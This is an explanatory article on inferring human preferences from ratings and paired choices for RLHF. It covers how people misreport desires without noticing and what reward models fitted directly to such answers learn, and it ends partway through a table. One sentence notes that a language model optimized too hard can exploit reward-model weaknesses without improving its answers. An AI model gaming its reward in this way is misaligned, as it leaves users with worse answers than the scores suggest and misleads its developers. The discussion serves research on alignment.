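# Inferring human preferences from survey answers when people misreport them without knowing it

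## What is the extra layer between survey answers and desires?

In preference learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers train models to estimate what people want from what they say, choose and do. Most often they use answers to questions, such as a rating from one to ten or a choice of the better of two texts. Developers of AI systems collect many such answers because they have few other cheap ways to find out which outputs people like. Each answer is evidence about what somebody wants, but it can mislead, sometimes in ways that the person answering does not notice.

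A *desire* is what a person wants and how strongly they want it. A *report* is their answer to a survey or annotation question. The *response process* is the layer between them, in which the person reads the question, recalls something relevant, forms a judgement and marks it on a scale. Researchers train a *preference model* on reports to score outcomes, including outcomes that nobody has rated yet.

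A woman rating restaurants on an app gives five stars to the best dinner of her life, for which she would gladly drive three hours again. She gives four stars to the sandwich shop beside her office, for which she would not cross town. Both ratings are honest, and she believes they express what she thinks. But a program that took her stars at face value and added them up would rank two sandwiches (eight stars) above one such dinner (five). Her *response curve*, the function that maps strength of desire to a number on a rating scale, flattens near the top. The result is *scale compression*, in which very different amounts of value get similar ratings. Asking her again next month would not help, since she would give the same stars for the same reason.

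### How AI developers use reports

Such misstatements matter for AI mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to score well on a model of human judgements. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method arose for tasks where it is hard to design a formula for good performance, such as writing a helpful reply, which most people can recognise when they see it.

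*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline as three stages. The pipeline starts with a language model that can already predict text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Good responses are expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct response.

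Comparing two responses is usually easier than composing an ideal one, and the second stage takes advantage of this. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. In one pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models, the prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. From many such choices developers fit a preference model that gives every response a score, r. Because its scores go on to train another system, they call it a *reward model*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

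P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the annotator should pick A about 73% of the time. If A scores three points more, that rises to about 95%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 100 to every score would not change them.

In the third stage, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. They subtract a penalty that grows as the language model diverges from its first-stage version, because a model optimized too heavily for the score can exploit weaknesses in the reward model without giving better answers. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't correct the fault.

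Liu and colleagues describe the score as a latent utility, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the comparisons reveal imperfectly. The Bradley-Terry formula allows only for random error. It is mathematically equivalent to assuming that an annotator adds a random amount to each response's true score and picks the response with the higher total. The annotator sometimes chooses the worse response, but less often as the gap between the true scores widens. This assumption is called *noisy rationality*.

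Real annotators may also consistently favor some responses for reasons that have little to do with quality. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of people comparing summaries. Their choices may depend on many facts about them that the reward model never receives as input, although developers assume that only the quality of the summaries matters. The formula has no separate term for those facts, so their effect on the choices ends up in the noise or the score.

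### Armstrong's sorting robot

The idea of an extra layer came up in the discussion of a much smaller model. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had been working on a procedure for combining a person's scattered and conflicting preferences into a single utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Its building blocks are *partial preferences*, which *Simple and composite partial preferences* illustrates with judgements such as "this painting is better than that one". A questioner elicits them by briefly describing an imaginary situation, so that the person pictures it and reaches a preference.

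In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applied the procedure to an imaginary robot. The robot stands in a room with four bins, and its task is to sort the blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") that arrive on a conveyor belt. Sloppy training has left it with preferences that are not quite consistent. A questioner asks the robot about each preference in many phrasings. The strength of its answer varies slightly with the phrasing, so each preference gets a mean weight and a standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary.

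For rubes, the robot ranks the rube bin above the blegg bin with a weight of 20. It ranks the rube bin above the floor and the floor above the blegg bin, each with a weight of 12. These answers conflict because the two smaller weights add up to 24, not 20. For bleggs, the bins are swapped and every weight is 3 lower, because the robot cares less about bleggs.

Armstrong had already found that simply adding up weighted preferences does not work. *Toy model piece #5: combining partial preferences* describes a case in which the sum gives two outcomes the same utility, although the only direct comparison between them ranked one above the other. The robot's utility therefore comes from a compromise that strains the stated weights as little as possible. Set the floor at zero, and let a rube be worth *a* in the right bin and −*a* in the wrong one. The published figures match a least-squares fit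 in which each comparison counts in proportion to its own weight, so that *a* minimises

20(2a − 20)² + 12(a − 12)² + 12(a − 12)².

The answer is *a* = 2,176/208, or about 10.46. It lies between the 10 that the first comparison implies and the 12 that the other two imply. The same calculation with weights of 17, 9 and 9 gives 8.60 for bleggs.

The fit uses only the mean weights. Armstrong acknowledges that this part of the example assumes its conclusion, because the differences between phrasings are artificial noise and he stipulates that a machine-learning algorithm would correctly recognise them as unimportant. The standard deviations are an optional later addition. The robot may have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about its own preferences or about how to interpret them. One is that rubes and bleggs should matter symmetrically, another is that only preferences involving the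 bins should count, and a third is that each weight should shrink by its standard deviation before the fit, so that unsteady answers count for less. With all three applied, the values fall to 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs.

None of these methods would catch an error like the restaurant-goer's. Scatter between phrasings measures only how much the answers vary, and a habit that shifts every answer in the same direction causes no variation. For example, a robot with the same job might care about the choice of bin with a strength of 200 but never give an answer above 20, however the questioner phrases the question. Its mean weight would be 20 and its standard deviation zero, so the rule that discounts unsteady answers would not discount this one.

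Meta-preferences alone do not fill the gap, because a robot unaware of its ceiling has no particular reason to ask for a correction. Armstrong does allow for ignorance in one case, where the robot would say before work starts that it does not care whether it or a companion fills the bins, but midway through turns out to care a good deal about not falling behind. If the robot has a meta-preference for going by its later estimates, the procedure can use those, even if the robot predicts them wrongly. But this replaces one report with a later one, and if the ceiling of 20 is still there, it distorts both.

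### One more level of indirection

A reader commented under Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* that models of humans "need precisely one more level of indirection than this". In programming, indirection means reaching one thing through another that points to it. Armstrong's procedure averages out the noise in the answers and infers the preference directly from them. With one more level, it would use the answers to infer a model of how the person answers, then use that model to infer the preference.

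The commenter thought the number of levels had to be precisely right. Modellers who use too few will fit human examples with a model that describes human behaviour badly, while those who use too many will get a model that predicts the world correctly but "doesn't contain something you can point to as the desires".

The commenter's example of the first failure is a model built on survey responses. People have systematic trouble with surveys without realizing it. For example, they struggle to use a consistent scale when some values are thousands of times larger than others. Suppose a survey asks how bad various events would be, from 0 to 100, and someone gives the death of a close friend 100. If a broken leg is a thousandth as bad to that person, the consistent answer for the leg is 0.1. If the form takes only whole numbers, that rounds to 0, the same as for a stubbed toe. Someone who writes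 40 may well rank the events correctly but still overstate how bad the leg is, relative to the death, by a factor of 400.

The comment ends with a wish for a model of humans that learns about such difficulties from data other than survey answers. The broken leg example shows why ratings alone may not be enough. An answer of 40 could come from a person who really minds a broken leg almost half as much as a friend's death, or from a person who squeezes large differences into a small range. These two people could fill in the rest of the form identically, but they would probably differ in how much they would pay or risk to avoid each event.

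Charlie Steiner, who has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, made a related complaint about Armstrong's wider research programme a few months before the toy model appeared. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner objected that the programme never has the AI build an explicit model of the person that could make the answers cohere. It repeatedly relies on "amnesiac single-shot modules" to do this, in effect people who answer one question at a time. Steiner also suspected that much of the hidden difficulty lay in eliciting the partial preferences, a step that the toy model assumes is already done.

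### Direct models, intermediate models and general predictors

The comment implies a choice between three designs, which differ in what they put between a desire *d* and a report *y*.

A *direct model* treats each survey answer as the person's desire plus random noise: y = d + noise. Armstrong's robot uses this kind of model, and so does the standard reward model, though its data are choices between two responses instead of numbers. Direct models are simple because developers need only the answers and can average out random mistakes by collecting more of them. But if people's answers are consistently biased, the bias becomes part of the estimated desire, and collecting more answers with the same bias makes the estimate converge on the wrong value.

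An *intermediate model* represents desires and the response process separately, as in y = f(d) + noise, where y is the survey answer, d is the desire and f is the response process. For example, f might be a response curve that modellers estimate along with the desires. They can also fit the model to other behaviour, such as purchases or journeys, as long as the same d has to account for all of it. A 2019 project, which Rohin Shah discussed in an interview with Filan (2020), tried to learn both people's goals and the systematic ways they fall short of pursuing those goals well. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, infers utilities using a cognitive science model of how people contrast the options in front of them, because those contrasts can change what people choose. With an intermediate model, modellers can estimate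 a habit of answering and remove its effect, even when the person is unaware of the habit. But they may describe the habit wrongly, or several combinations of habit and desire may fit the data equally well, so that the data can't show which is true.

A *general predictor* has no part set aside for *d*. Its developers train it on whatever they know about people and situations, and judge it only by how well it forecasts what people will say and do. It can learn habits that no psychologist has described, and nobody has to choose a form for *f*. But it may forecast well without containing anything that a user could identify as a desire. Steiner attributed this danger to human values appearing only in "a narrow zone of abstraction". For example, the model might correctly forecast that the woman with the phone app will give the sandwich shop four stars and drive three hours for the dinner, yet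 have no component that represents how much she wants either meal.

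## How do people misuse rating scales without noticing?

An intermediate model can correct people's answers only if the answers go wrong in regular ways. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers were studying those ways long before anyone trained AI systems on ratings. Most of what they found falls under four faults, which fit into one formula. Suppose a person gives an item the rating y, and d is how much they really want it:

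y = a + b·f(d) + noise

The noise is random inconsistency, which makes the same person answer the same question differently on different days. The numbers a and b stand for personal habits. Someone with a high a rates everything generously, and someone with a high b spreads their answers to the ends of the scale. The function f is the response curve. Its shape can change with context, meaning the wording of the question and the other items on the form. It may also flatten in much the same way for nearly everyone, which is called scale compression.

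Asking a question twice reveals the noise, and comparing people who rated the same items helps estimate a and b. Neither comparison reveals a bend in f that everyone shares.

### Random inconsistency and personal habits

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many American voters gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question again after a long interval. He concluded that these voters had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

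People are somewhat more consistent about things that concern them, but they still often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The second figure comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is hard to distinguish from chance.

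Some misuse comes from steady personal habits, which survey researchers call *response styles*. The best known are favoring the ends of the scale, favoring the middle, and agreeing with whatever the question states. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) showed the habit of agreeing in an American survey. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, and about 57% of a second group agreed with the reverse. Since the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would presumably have agreed with both.

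These habits also last. Bert Weijters, Maggie Geuens and Niels Schillewaert (2010) gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart, with entirely different questions, and found that much of each person's response style carried over, so a retest would not reveal it. Suppose two annotators feel the same way about a set of answers, but one scores them between 40 and 60 and the other between 5 and 95. Under a direct model, the second would appear to care far more about the differences. Rescaling each person's answers can remove part of this error, but it can also erase real differences in how much people care.

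### Wording and context

Small changes in wording can change how many people say yes to a question. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, describes a 1950s experiment that asked whether anything "should", "could" or "might" be done to make it easier for people to pay medical bills. The share who said yes was 82% for "should", 77% for "could" and 63% for "might". Carson takes this as a sign that people read carefully, since the three questions have different meanings. But a researcher who treated the questions as interchangeable would wrongly conclude that people's opinions had changed.

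The other items on a form matter too. The psychologist Allen Parducci explained their effect with *range-frequency theory*. According to this theory, people place an item on a rating scale by compromising between two rules. One rule looks at where the item lies between the lowest and highest items in view. The other looks at its rank, as if the person were trying to use every part of the scale equally often. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the compromise as

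J = wR + (1 − w)F

Here J is the judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, R is the share of the range below the item, and F is the share of the items below it. The weight w is often close to one half.

In a 1968 experiment, participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each sum from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per card, mostly near the top of that range. Another group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won an average of 14 cents per card, but the first group's average rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. These are close to the ratings of 4.5 and 3.5 that the formula predicts when w is one half.

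The formula also shows how someone might give a broken leg 40 out of 100, even if it is only a thousandth as bad to them as a friend's death. Suppose the form lists five events, with the death the worst, the broken leg second, and the mildest event close to zero. The leg lies about 0.001 of the way up the range, but three of the four other events are milder, so its rank value is 0.75. With equal weights on the two values, the judgement is about 38 out of 100. If the form listed several worse injuries instead of mild annoyances, the broken leg would get a much lower score.

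The theory has held up well. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, asked people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, given what others earned for the same work. They varied the range of others' pay and how salaries clustered within it. Of the six theories they compared, only range-frequency theory accounted for all the results. Participants' own incomes also seemed to affect their ratings, which suggests that people draw on their own circumstances as well as the context the survey gives them.

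In Mellers and Birnbaum's (1983) version of the theory, people apply a judgement function that depends on the context to a subjective value that stays the same. This means the response curve f has a different shape in each context. Their version fits the idea of an intermediate model, but it assumes that context changes only the report. Parducci instead treats the ratings in the card experiment as measures of actual pleasure, which would mean that one group really did enjoy its 14 cents more.

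Changing the kind of question can even reverse a ranking. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) showed people pairs of bets of roughly equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one when they priced the bets one at a time, a pattern called *preference reversal*. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing.

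In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by using real money and other controls, but the reversals persisted. The original experiments compared choices with prices, and psychologists have since found reversals between choices and ratings too. If one developer collected choices and another collected scores from the same annotators, they could therefore rank some answers in opposite orders.

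### Scale compression

The best evidence that nearly everyone's ratings bend in the same way comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. The psychologist S. S. Stevens compared two ways of asking people how loud a tone sounds. In *category rating*, listeners assign each tone to a fixed category, such as 1 to 7, and try to keep the categories evenly spaced. In *magnitude estimation*, they use any numbers they like, but a tone that sounds twice as loud must get a number twice as large. If listeners followed both instructions perfectly, plotting one set of answers against the other would give a straight line.

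Stevens and Eugene Galanter made this comparison in *Ratio scales and category scales for a dozen perceptual continua* (1957). According to Stevens's summary of the results in *On the psychophysical law* (1957), the graph was close to straight for qualities that concern what kind of thing something is or where it is, such as pitch and position. It curved for qualities that concern how much of something there is. Category ratings of length, area, number, duration, heaviness, lightness, brightness and loudness all rose steeply at first and then flattened.

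Stevens attributed the curve to people's ability to tell stimuli apart, which is good at the low end and poor at the high end. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) gives an example in sones, a unit of perceived loudness. Listeners would confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, although the first gap is twice as large. Categories therefore tend to be wider where differences are harder to notice.

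In an idealised case, every category would cover the same number of just-noticeable steps, and each step would be proportional to the magnitude m at that point. The rating would then follow a logarithm, such as

rating = 1 + 2·log₁₀(m)

If each tenfold increase in magnitude added two points to a rating, magnitudes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would get ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A program that treated those ratings as amounts would calculate that the largest magnitude was seven times the smallest, when it was a thousand times as large. Real category scales usually compress differences less than this.

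The comparison shows that people use at least one of the scales nonlinearly, but not which one. Stevens trusted magnitude estimates, though he conceded that each method of this kind may have its own biases. Norman Anderson, another American psychologist, defended category ratings and thought that people distort numbers when they estimate magnitudes. Findings about the loudness of a tone also may not hold for the strength of a desire. We can say with some confidence that, for desires too, two reasonable ways of asking "how much?" disagree in the same direction for most people, and that a fixed scale leaves less room for large differences.

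### Willingness to pay for birds

People can give very different quantities nearly the same value even when the scale has no upper limit. Economists often value things that nobody sells using *contingent valuation*, a survey that asks people what they would pay for them. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to use such a survey to calculate damages, and hired researchers to examine the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) report the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. In a foreword, one of the researchers states that Exxon had no say in the choice of studies.

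In the best-known experiment, shoppers at two malls in Georgia read about migratory birds that die in ponds of waste oil. Wire-net covers over the ponds would save the birds, and households would pay for the covers through higher prices. Each shopper received one of three questionnaires at random, in which the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. About 400 people completed each version and wrote down the most they would pay. The researchers removed protest answers, implausibly large sums and statistical outliers, which left about 285 answers per version.

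| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The average payment was 10% higher when the number of birds was a hundred times larger, and statistical tests found no reliable difference between the versions. If payments grew as a power of the number of birds, the exponent would be about 0.02, compared with 1 if payments were proportional to the number of birds. Economists call this weak response to quantity *scope insensitivity*.

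Carson, who defends contingent valuation, found several faults in the study. One was that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a reader who thought in percentages saw little difference between them. After trimming the most extreme answers, Carson found that payments rose significantly with those percentages. Carson still accepts that the study is probably evidence of insensitivity, if one is willing to rely on a quick survey in a mall.

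A follow-up by David Schkade and John Payne used the same three versions but asked people to think aloud as they answered. Carson reanalyzed the data and found that two very large answers had hidden a rise in the average payment as the number of birds increased. Without those answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88. This is weak evidence because each group had fewer than 30 people. Even in these results, the average payment grew by less than two thirds while the number of birds grew a hundredfold.

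Carson points to more than 30 other tests with separate groups of respondents and argues that good survey design can usually avoid outright insensitivity. But the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, still describes contingent valuation as controversial, and notes that the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012.

Under economic theory, people should not pay less for more of something they want, but they need not pay in proportion. Some shoppers may have cared about whether the species would survive, or about doing their part, and hardly at all about the number of birds. For them, $25 would have been an accurate answer. The experiment can't distinguish these shoppers from others who cared much more about saving 200,000 birds than a smaller number but wrote the same sum because it seemed a normal amount to give.

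### Inconsistency in AI training data

Several of these faults appear in the ratings that developers use to train AI systems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

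By this standard, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 36.7%. Both figures probably overstate the problem. In the main PRISM count, only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits better with a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, about 55% of which were inconsistent. Pairs were matched by how similar their prompts were, and PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to one prompt, so some of the gaps may be honest judgements that one answer was better. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved the same answer, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model.

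The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was worse than the other. The remaining three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, which makes them a cleaner test. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

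These pairs also show why random inconsistency and sensitivity to wording need different treatment. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out and the group averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when the wording changed. Recruiting more annotators would make each of those two averages more precise but would not close the gap between them.

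Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 exact repeats in PRISM into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | One annotator's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference to report | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
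| Measurement artifact | A mistake in carrying out the task | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that has not yet settled | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers would leave out or discount non-attitudes, improve the questions behind constructed preferences, fix the task or screen annotators where there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. But the categories are hard to tell apart. The researchers sorted cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They judged that nobody could about greetings, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce identical scores. Because they examined only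 inconsistent pairs, their counts do not show how common each category is among ratings in general.

Range-frequency theory offers another possible explanation for the greeting's scores. If the annotator saw it once beside a broken reply and once beside a warmer one, they could reasonably have scored it high the one time and low the other. The difference would then reflect context, and the annotator might have mildly liked the greeting all along.

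Checking whether a person's scores stay the same can't detect mistakes they make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each could repeat their own scores every time.

The paper's most worrying result is that less consistent annotators were more lenient. The more consistent half rated PluriHarms requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pulls verdicts towards permissiveness rather than cancelling out.

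This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, however. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variance of scores within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. By this measure, someone who gives 100 to every request that sounds dangerous will look both strict and consistent, while someone who separates mild from serious requests within a theme will look less consistent. Some of the correlation may therefore come from how people use the scale rather than from unstable judgements.

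To see whether this would matter in practice, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a request scored above 50 for harm. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 flips when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, with no explanation of how these counts lead to 18.6%. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can change the verdict, but not which verdicts were right. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

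Developers could not easily screen out the inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Inconsistency also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness probably does not fully explain it.

### Why people do not notice

Even careful people may not notice that they are misusing a scale. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot directly observe what causes their judgements and instead give reasons that sound plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and were about four times as likely to prefer the pair on the far right as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested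 it.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that many such experiments require too much of people, because participants who see only one version of a situation cannot know how they would have reacted to another. The objection limits what the experiments show about introspection, but most people who fill in surveys are in the same position. A shopper who read only the version with 2,000 birds could not have known that others were offering the same $25 for 200,000.

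People can also fail to notice that an answer is not theirs. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice, but sometimes used a card trick to swap in the other photograph. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers named this *choice blindness*.

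Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to rating scales. Passers-by rated their agreement with moral statements on a trick questionnaire, which then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed position as their own. Someone who misses a complete reversal seems unlikely to notice that a score is 20 points too high, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

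People may notice more of the switches with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but guided some participants through a detailed interview about how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the switches. Annotators who score hundreds of answers in a session don't get this kind of interview.

Annotators also get little feedback. Someone who pays too much for a coat notices when money runs short, but someone who overrates a broken leg on a form faces no consequence or correction. Carson observes that survey respondents often do not realise they have understood a question differently from the person who wrote it. In one American poll by Roper, 22% of respondents appeared to say that the Holocaust had never happened. The question contained a confusing double negative, and the figure fell to 1% after Roper reworded it.

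Practice doesn't necessarily help people foresee how context will affect their own satisfaction. Parducci built a computer game to study this, and players regularly got worse as they went on. Parducci's explanation is that players were rewarded immediately for reaching a new high, while the harm came later and in small amounts, as ordinary outcomes began to look poor by comparison.

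## What does a model fitted directly to the answers learn?

A direct model treats survey answers as accurate. How much harm this does depends on how developers fit the model and what they use its scores for.

### Ratings

Suppose a developer has many ratings of one item and wants the single score s that fits them best. The usual measure of fit is squared error, the average of (s − y)² over all the ratings y. If m is the mean rating, this average splits into two parts:

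average of (s − y)² = (s − m)² + variance of the ratings

The choice of s has no effect on the variance, and the other part falls to zero when s equals m. The best score is therefore m, the mean rating. With more ratings, the random noise averages out and the mean approaches the *expected report*, f(d), which is the desire d passed through the response curve f. If a neural network scores thousands of items, its score for each one also approaches the expected report, provided the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

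*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this method recovers the average utility of each option, even when people differ in ways the model has no data about. But the proof assumes that people report their utilities exactly. If they report f(d) instead, the same algebra shows that the method recovers the average of f(d).

If an item's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of 100 ratings will typically be about 1.5 points from f(d), and the mean of 10,000 about 0.15 points from it, but both means can still be far from d.

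### When order is enough

Take a woman for whom outcomes A, B and C are worth 1, 10 and 1,000. These numbers measure how strongly she wants each outcome, so a 1% chance of C is exactly as attractive to her as B for certain. She compresses the scale, as Stevens's listeners did with loudness, and rates outcomes by the formula

rating = 10 + 30·log₁₀(value)

This gives A a rating of 10, B 40 and C 100. She rates getting nothing at 0. A direct model with unlimited data would learn exactly these four numbers. They are in the right order, so a program that could give her any one of the outcomes would correctly pick C. But the same program would choose wrongly in each of these cases:

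| Choice | By value | By rating |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of C, or B for certain | 50 against 10 | 5 against 40 |
| One C, or three Bs | 1,000 against 30 | 100 against 120 |
| C for one person in ten and nothing for the rest, or B for all ten (average per person) | 100 against 10 | 10 against 40 |

The last row rests on the assumptions that all ten people share her values and rating habits, and that it makes sense to average values across people, which some economists deny. In the first row, she would want the gamble whenever the chance of C was above 1%, but the program would reject it until the chance passed 40%.

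Knowing the order of a person's preferences is enough to pick the best item from a list when the outcomes are certain and only that person's desires count. Choosing between gambles, or adding or averaging over people, also requires knowing how strong the preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that only two kinds of change to the scores make no difference when a system maximizes an average. Developers can multiply every score by the same positive number, and they can add a constant to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. Taking logarithms is neither, so it can change which system comes out best.

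Training a chatbot requires knowing how much people prefer one response to another, because a change that improves its responses to one prompt may worsen its responses to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while training a language model on paired choices. The fit improved overall, but for 27% of the prompts it ended up worse than at the start.

They also prove that the order of preferences alone cannot settle such trade-offs. For example, one chatbot may be better at answering a medical question and another at polishing a letter. Two people agree about which response is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the letter. Since their answers are identical, any training method would have to pick the same chatbot for both, and one of them would get the chatbot they like less.

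### Paired choices

Many developers avoid rating scales by asking annotators to choose between two responses, X and Y, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula. If p is the share of the time that annotators pick X, the formula can be rearranged to give the gap between the scores:

r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For example, a response that wins 99% of the time scores about 4.6 points higher than its rival. The gap measures how consistently people choose, whatever their reasons. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one response gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better response in both pairs, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important.

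*ResponseRank* (2025) partly defends the formula. Choices come closer to unanimity as the difference in utility grows, so they contain information about strength of preference, and neural networks can apply that information to similar pairs. This works if people make fewer mistakes as more is at stake, at the rate the formula assumes. It fails when a trivial difference is easy to see or an important one is hard to see. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of responses, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so the model has to estimate p entirely from other pairs.

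The woman in the example shows how much information choices can lose. Suppose she compares every pair among nothing, A, B and C, and always picks the one she wants more. The formula would then push the scores infinitely far apart, so developers add a penalty on large scores. The model learns only that C and B are her top two and that A and nothing are her bottom two. By symmetry, it gives C and B the same gap as A and nothing, although the difference between C and B matters 990 times as much to her.

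If she sometimes makes mistakes, the gaps become more informative, but they may reflect her impressions rather than her desires. Suppose her impressions are as compressed as her ratings, and her mistakes follow the pattern that the formula assumes. The model would then place C twice as far above B as B is above A, although the difference in value between C and B is 110 times the difference between B and A.

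Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the missing amounts matter in practice. Annotators chose between responses to three prompts and stated how much they would pay for each improvement. They then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. Training on the choices favored the model they preferred in 83% of 401 cases, and training on the stated amounts did so in 90%. In this small test, the choices alone were usually enough, but adding amounts corrected some of the mistakes.

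Paired choices also preserve any bias that all annotators share. Suppose annotators judge each answer by its quality plus 1.5 points if its tone is confident. A confident answer of quality 2 then totals 3.5, and a cautious answer of quality 3 totals 3. Annotators will pick the confident answer about 62% of the time, and the model will score it half a point higher.

### Why different people's choices add up to a vote

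When people want different things, a model fitted to their choices can fail even to rank the options correctly by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and whatever causes their mistakes.

They show that with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called *Borda count*, which here is an option's average win rate against the other options. The result holds when developers have unlimited data, compare all pairs equally often and let each option have its own score.

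*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-fitting model gives higher scores to options that win more often. In that model, each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options:

| Option | Value to each person | Average value | Average win rate |
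|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| Y | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

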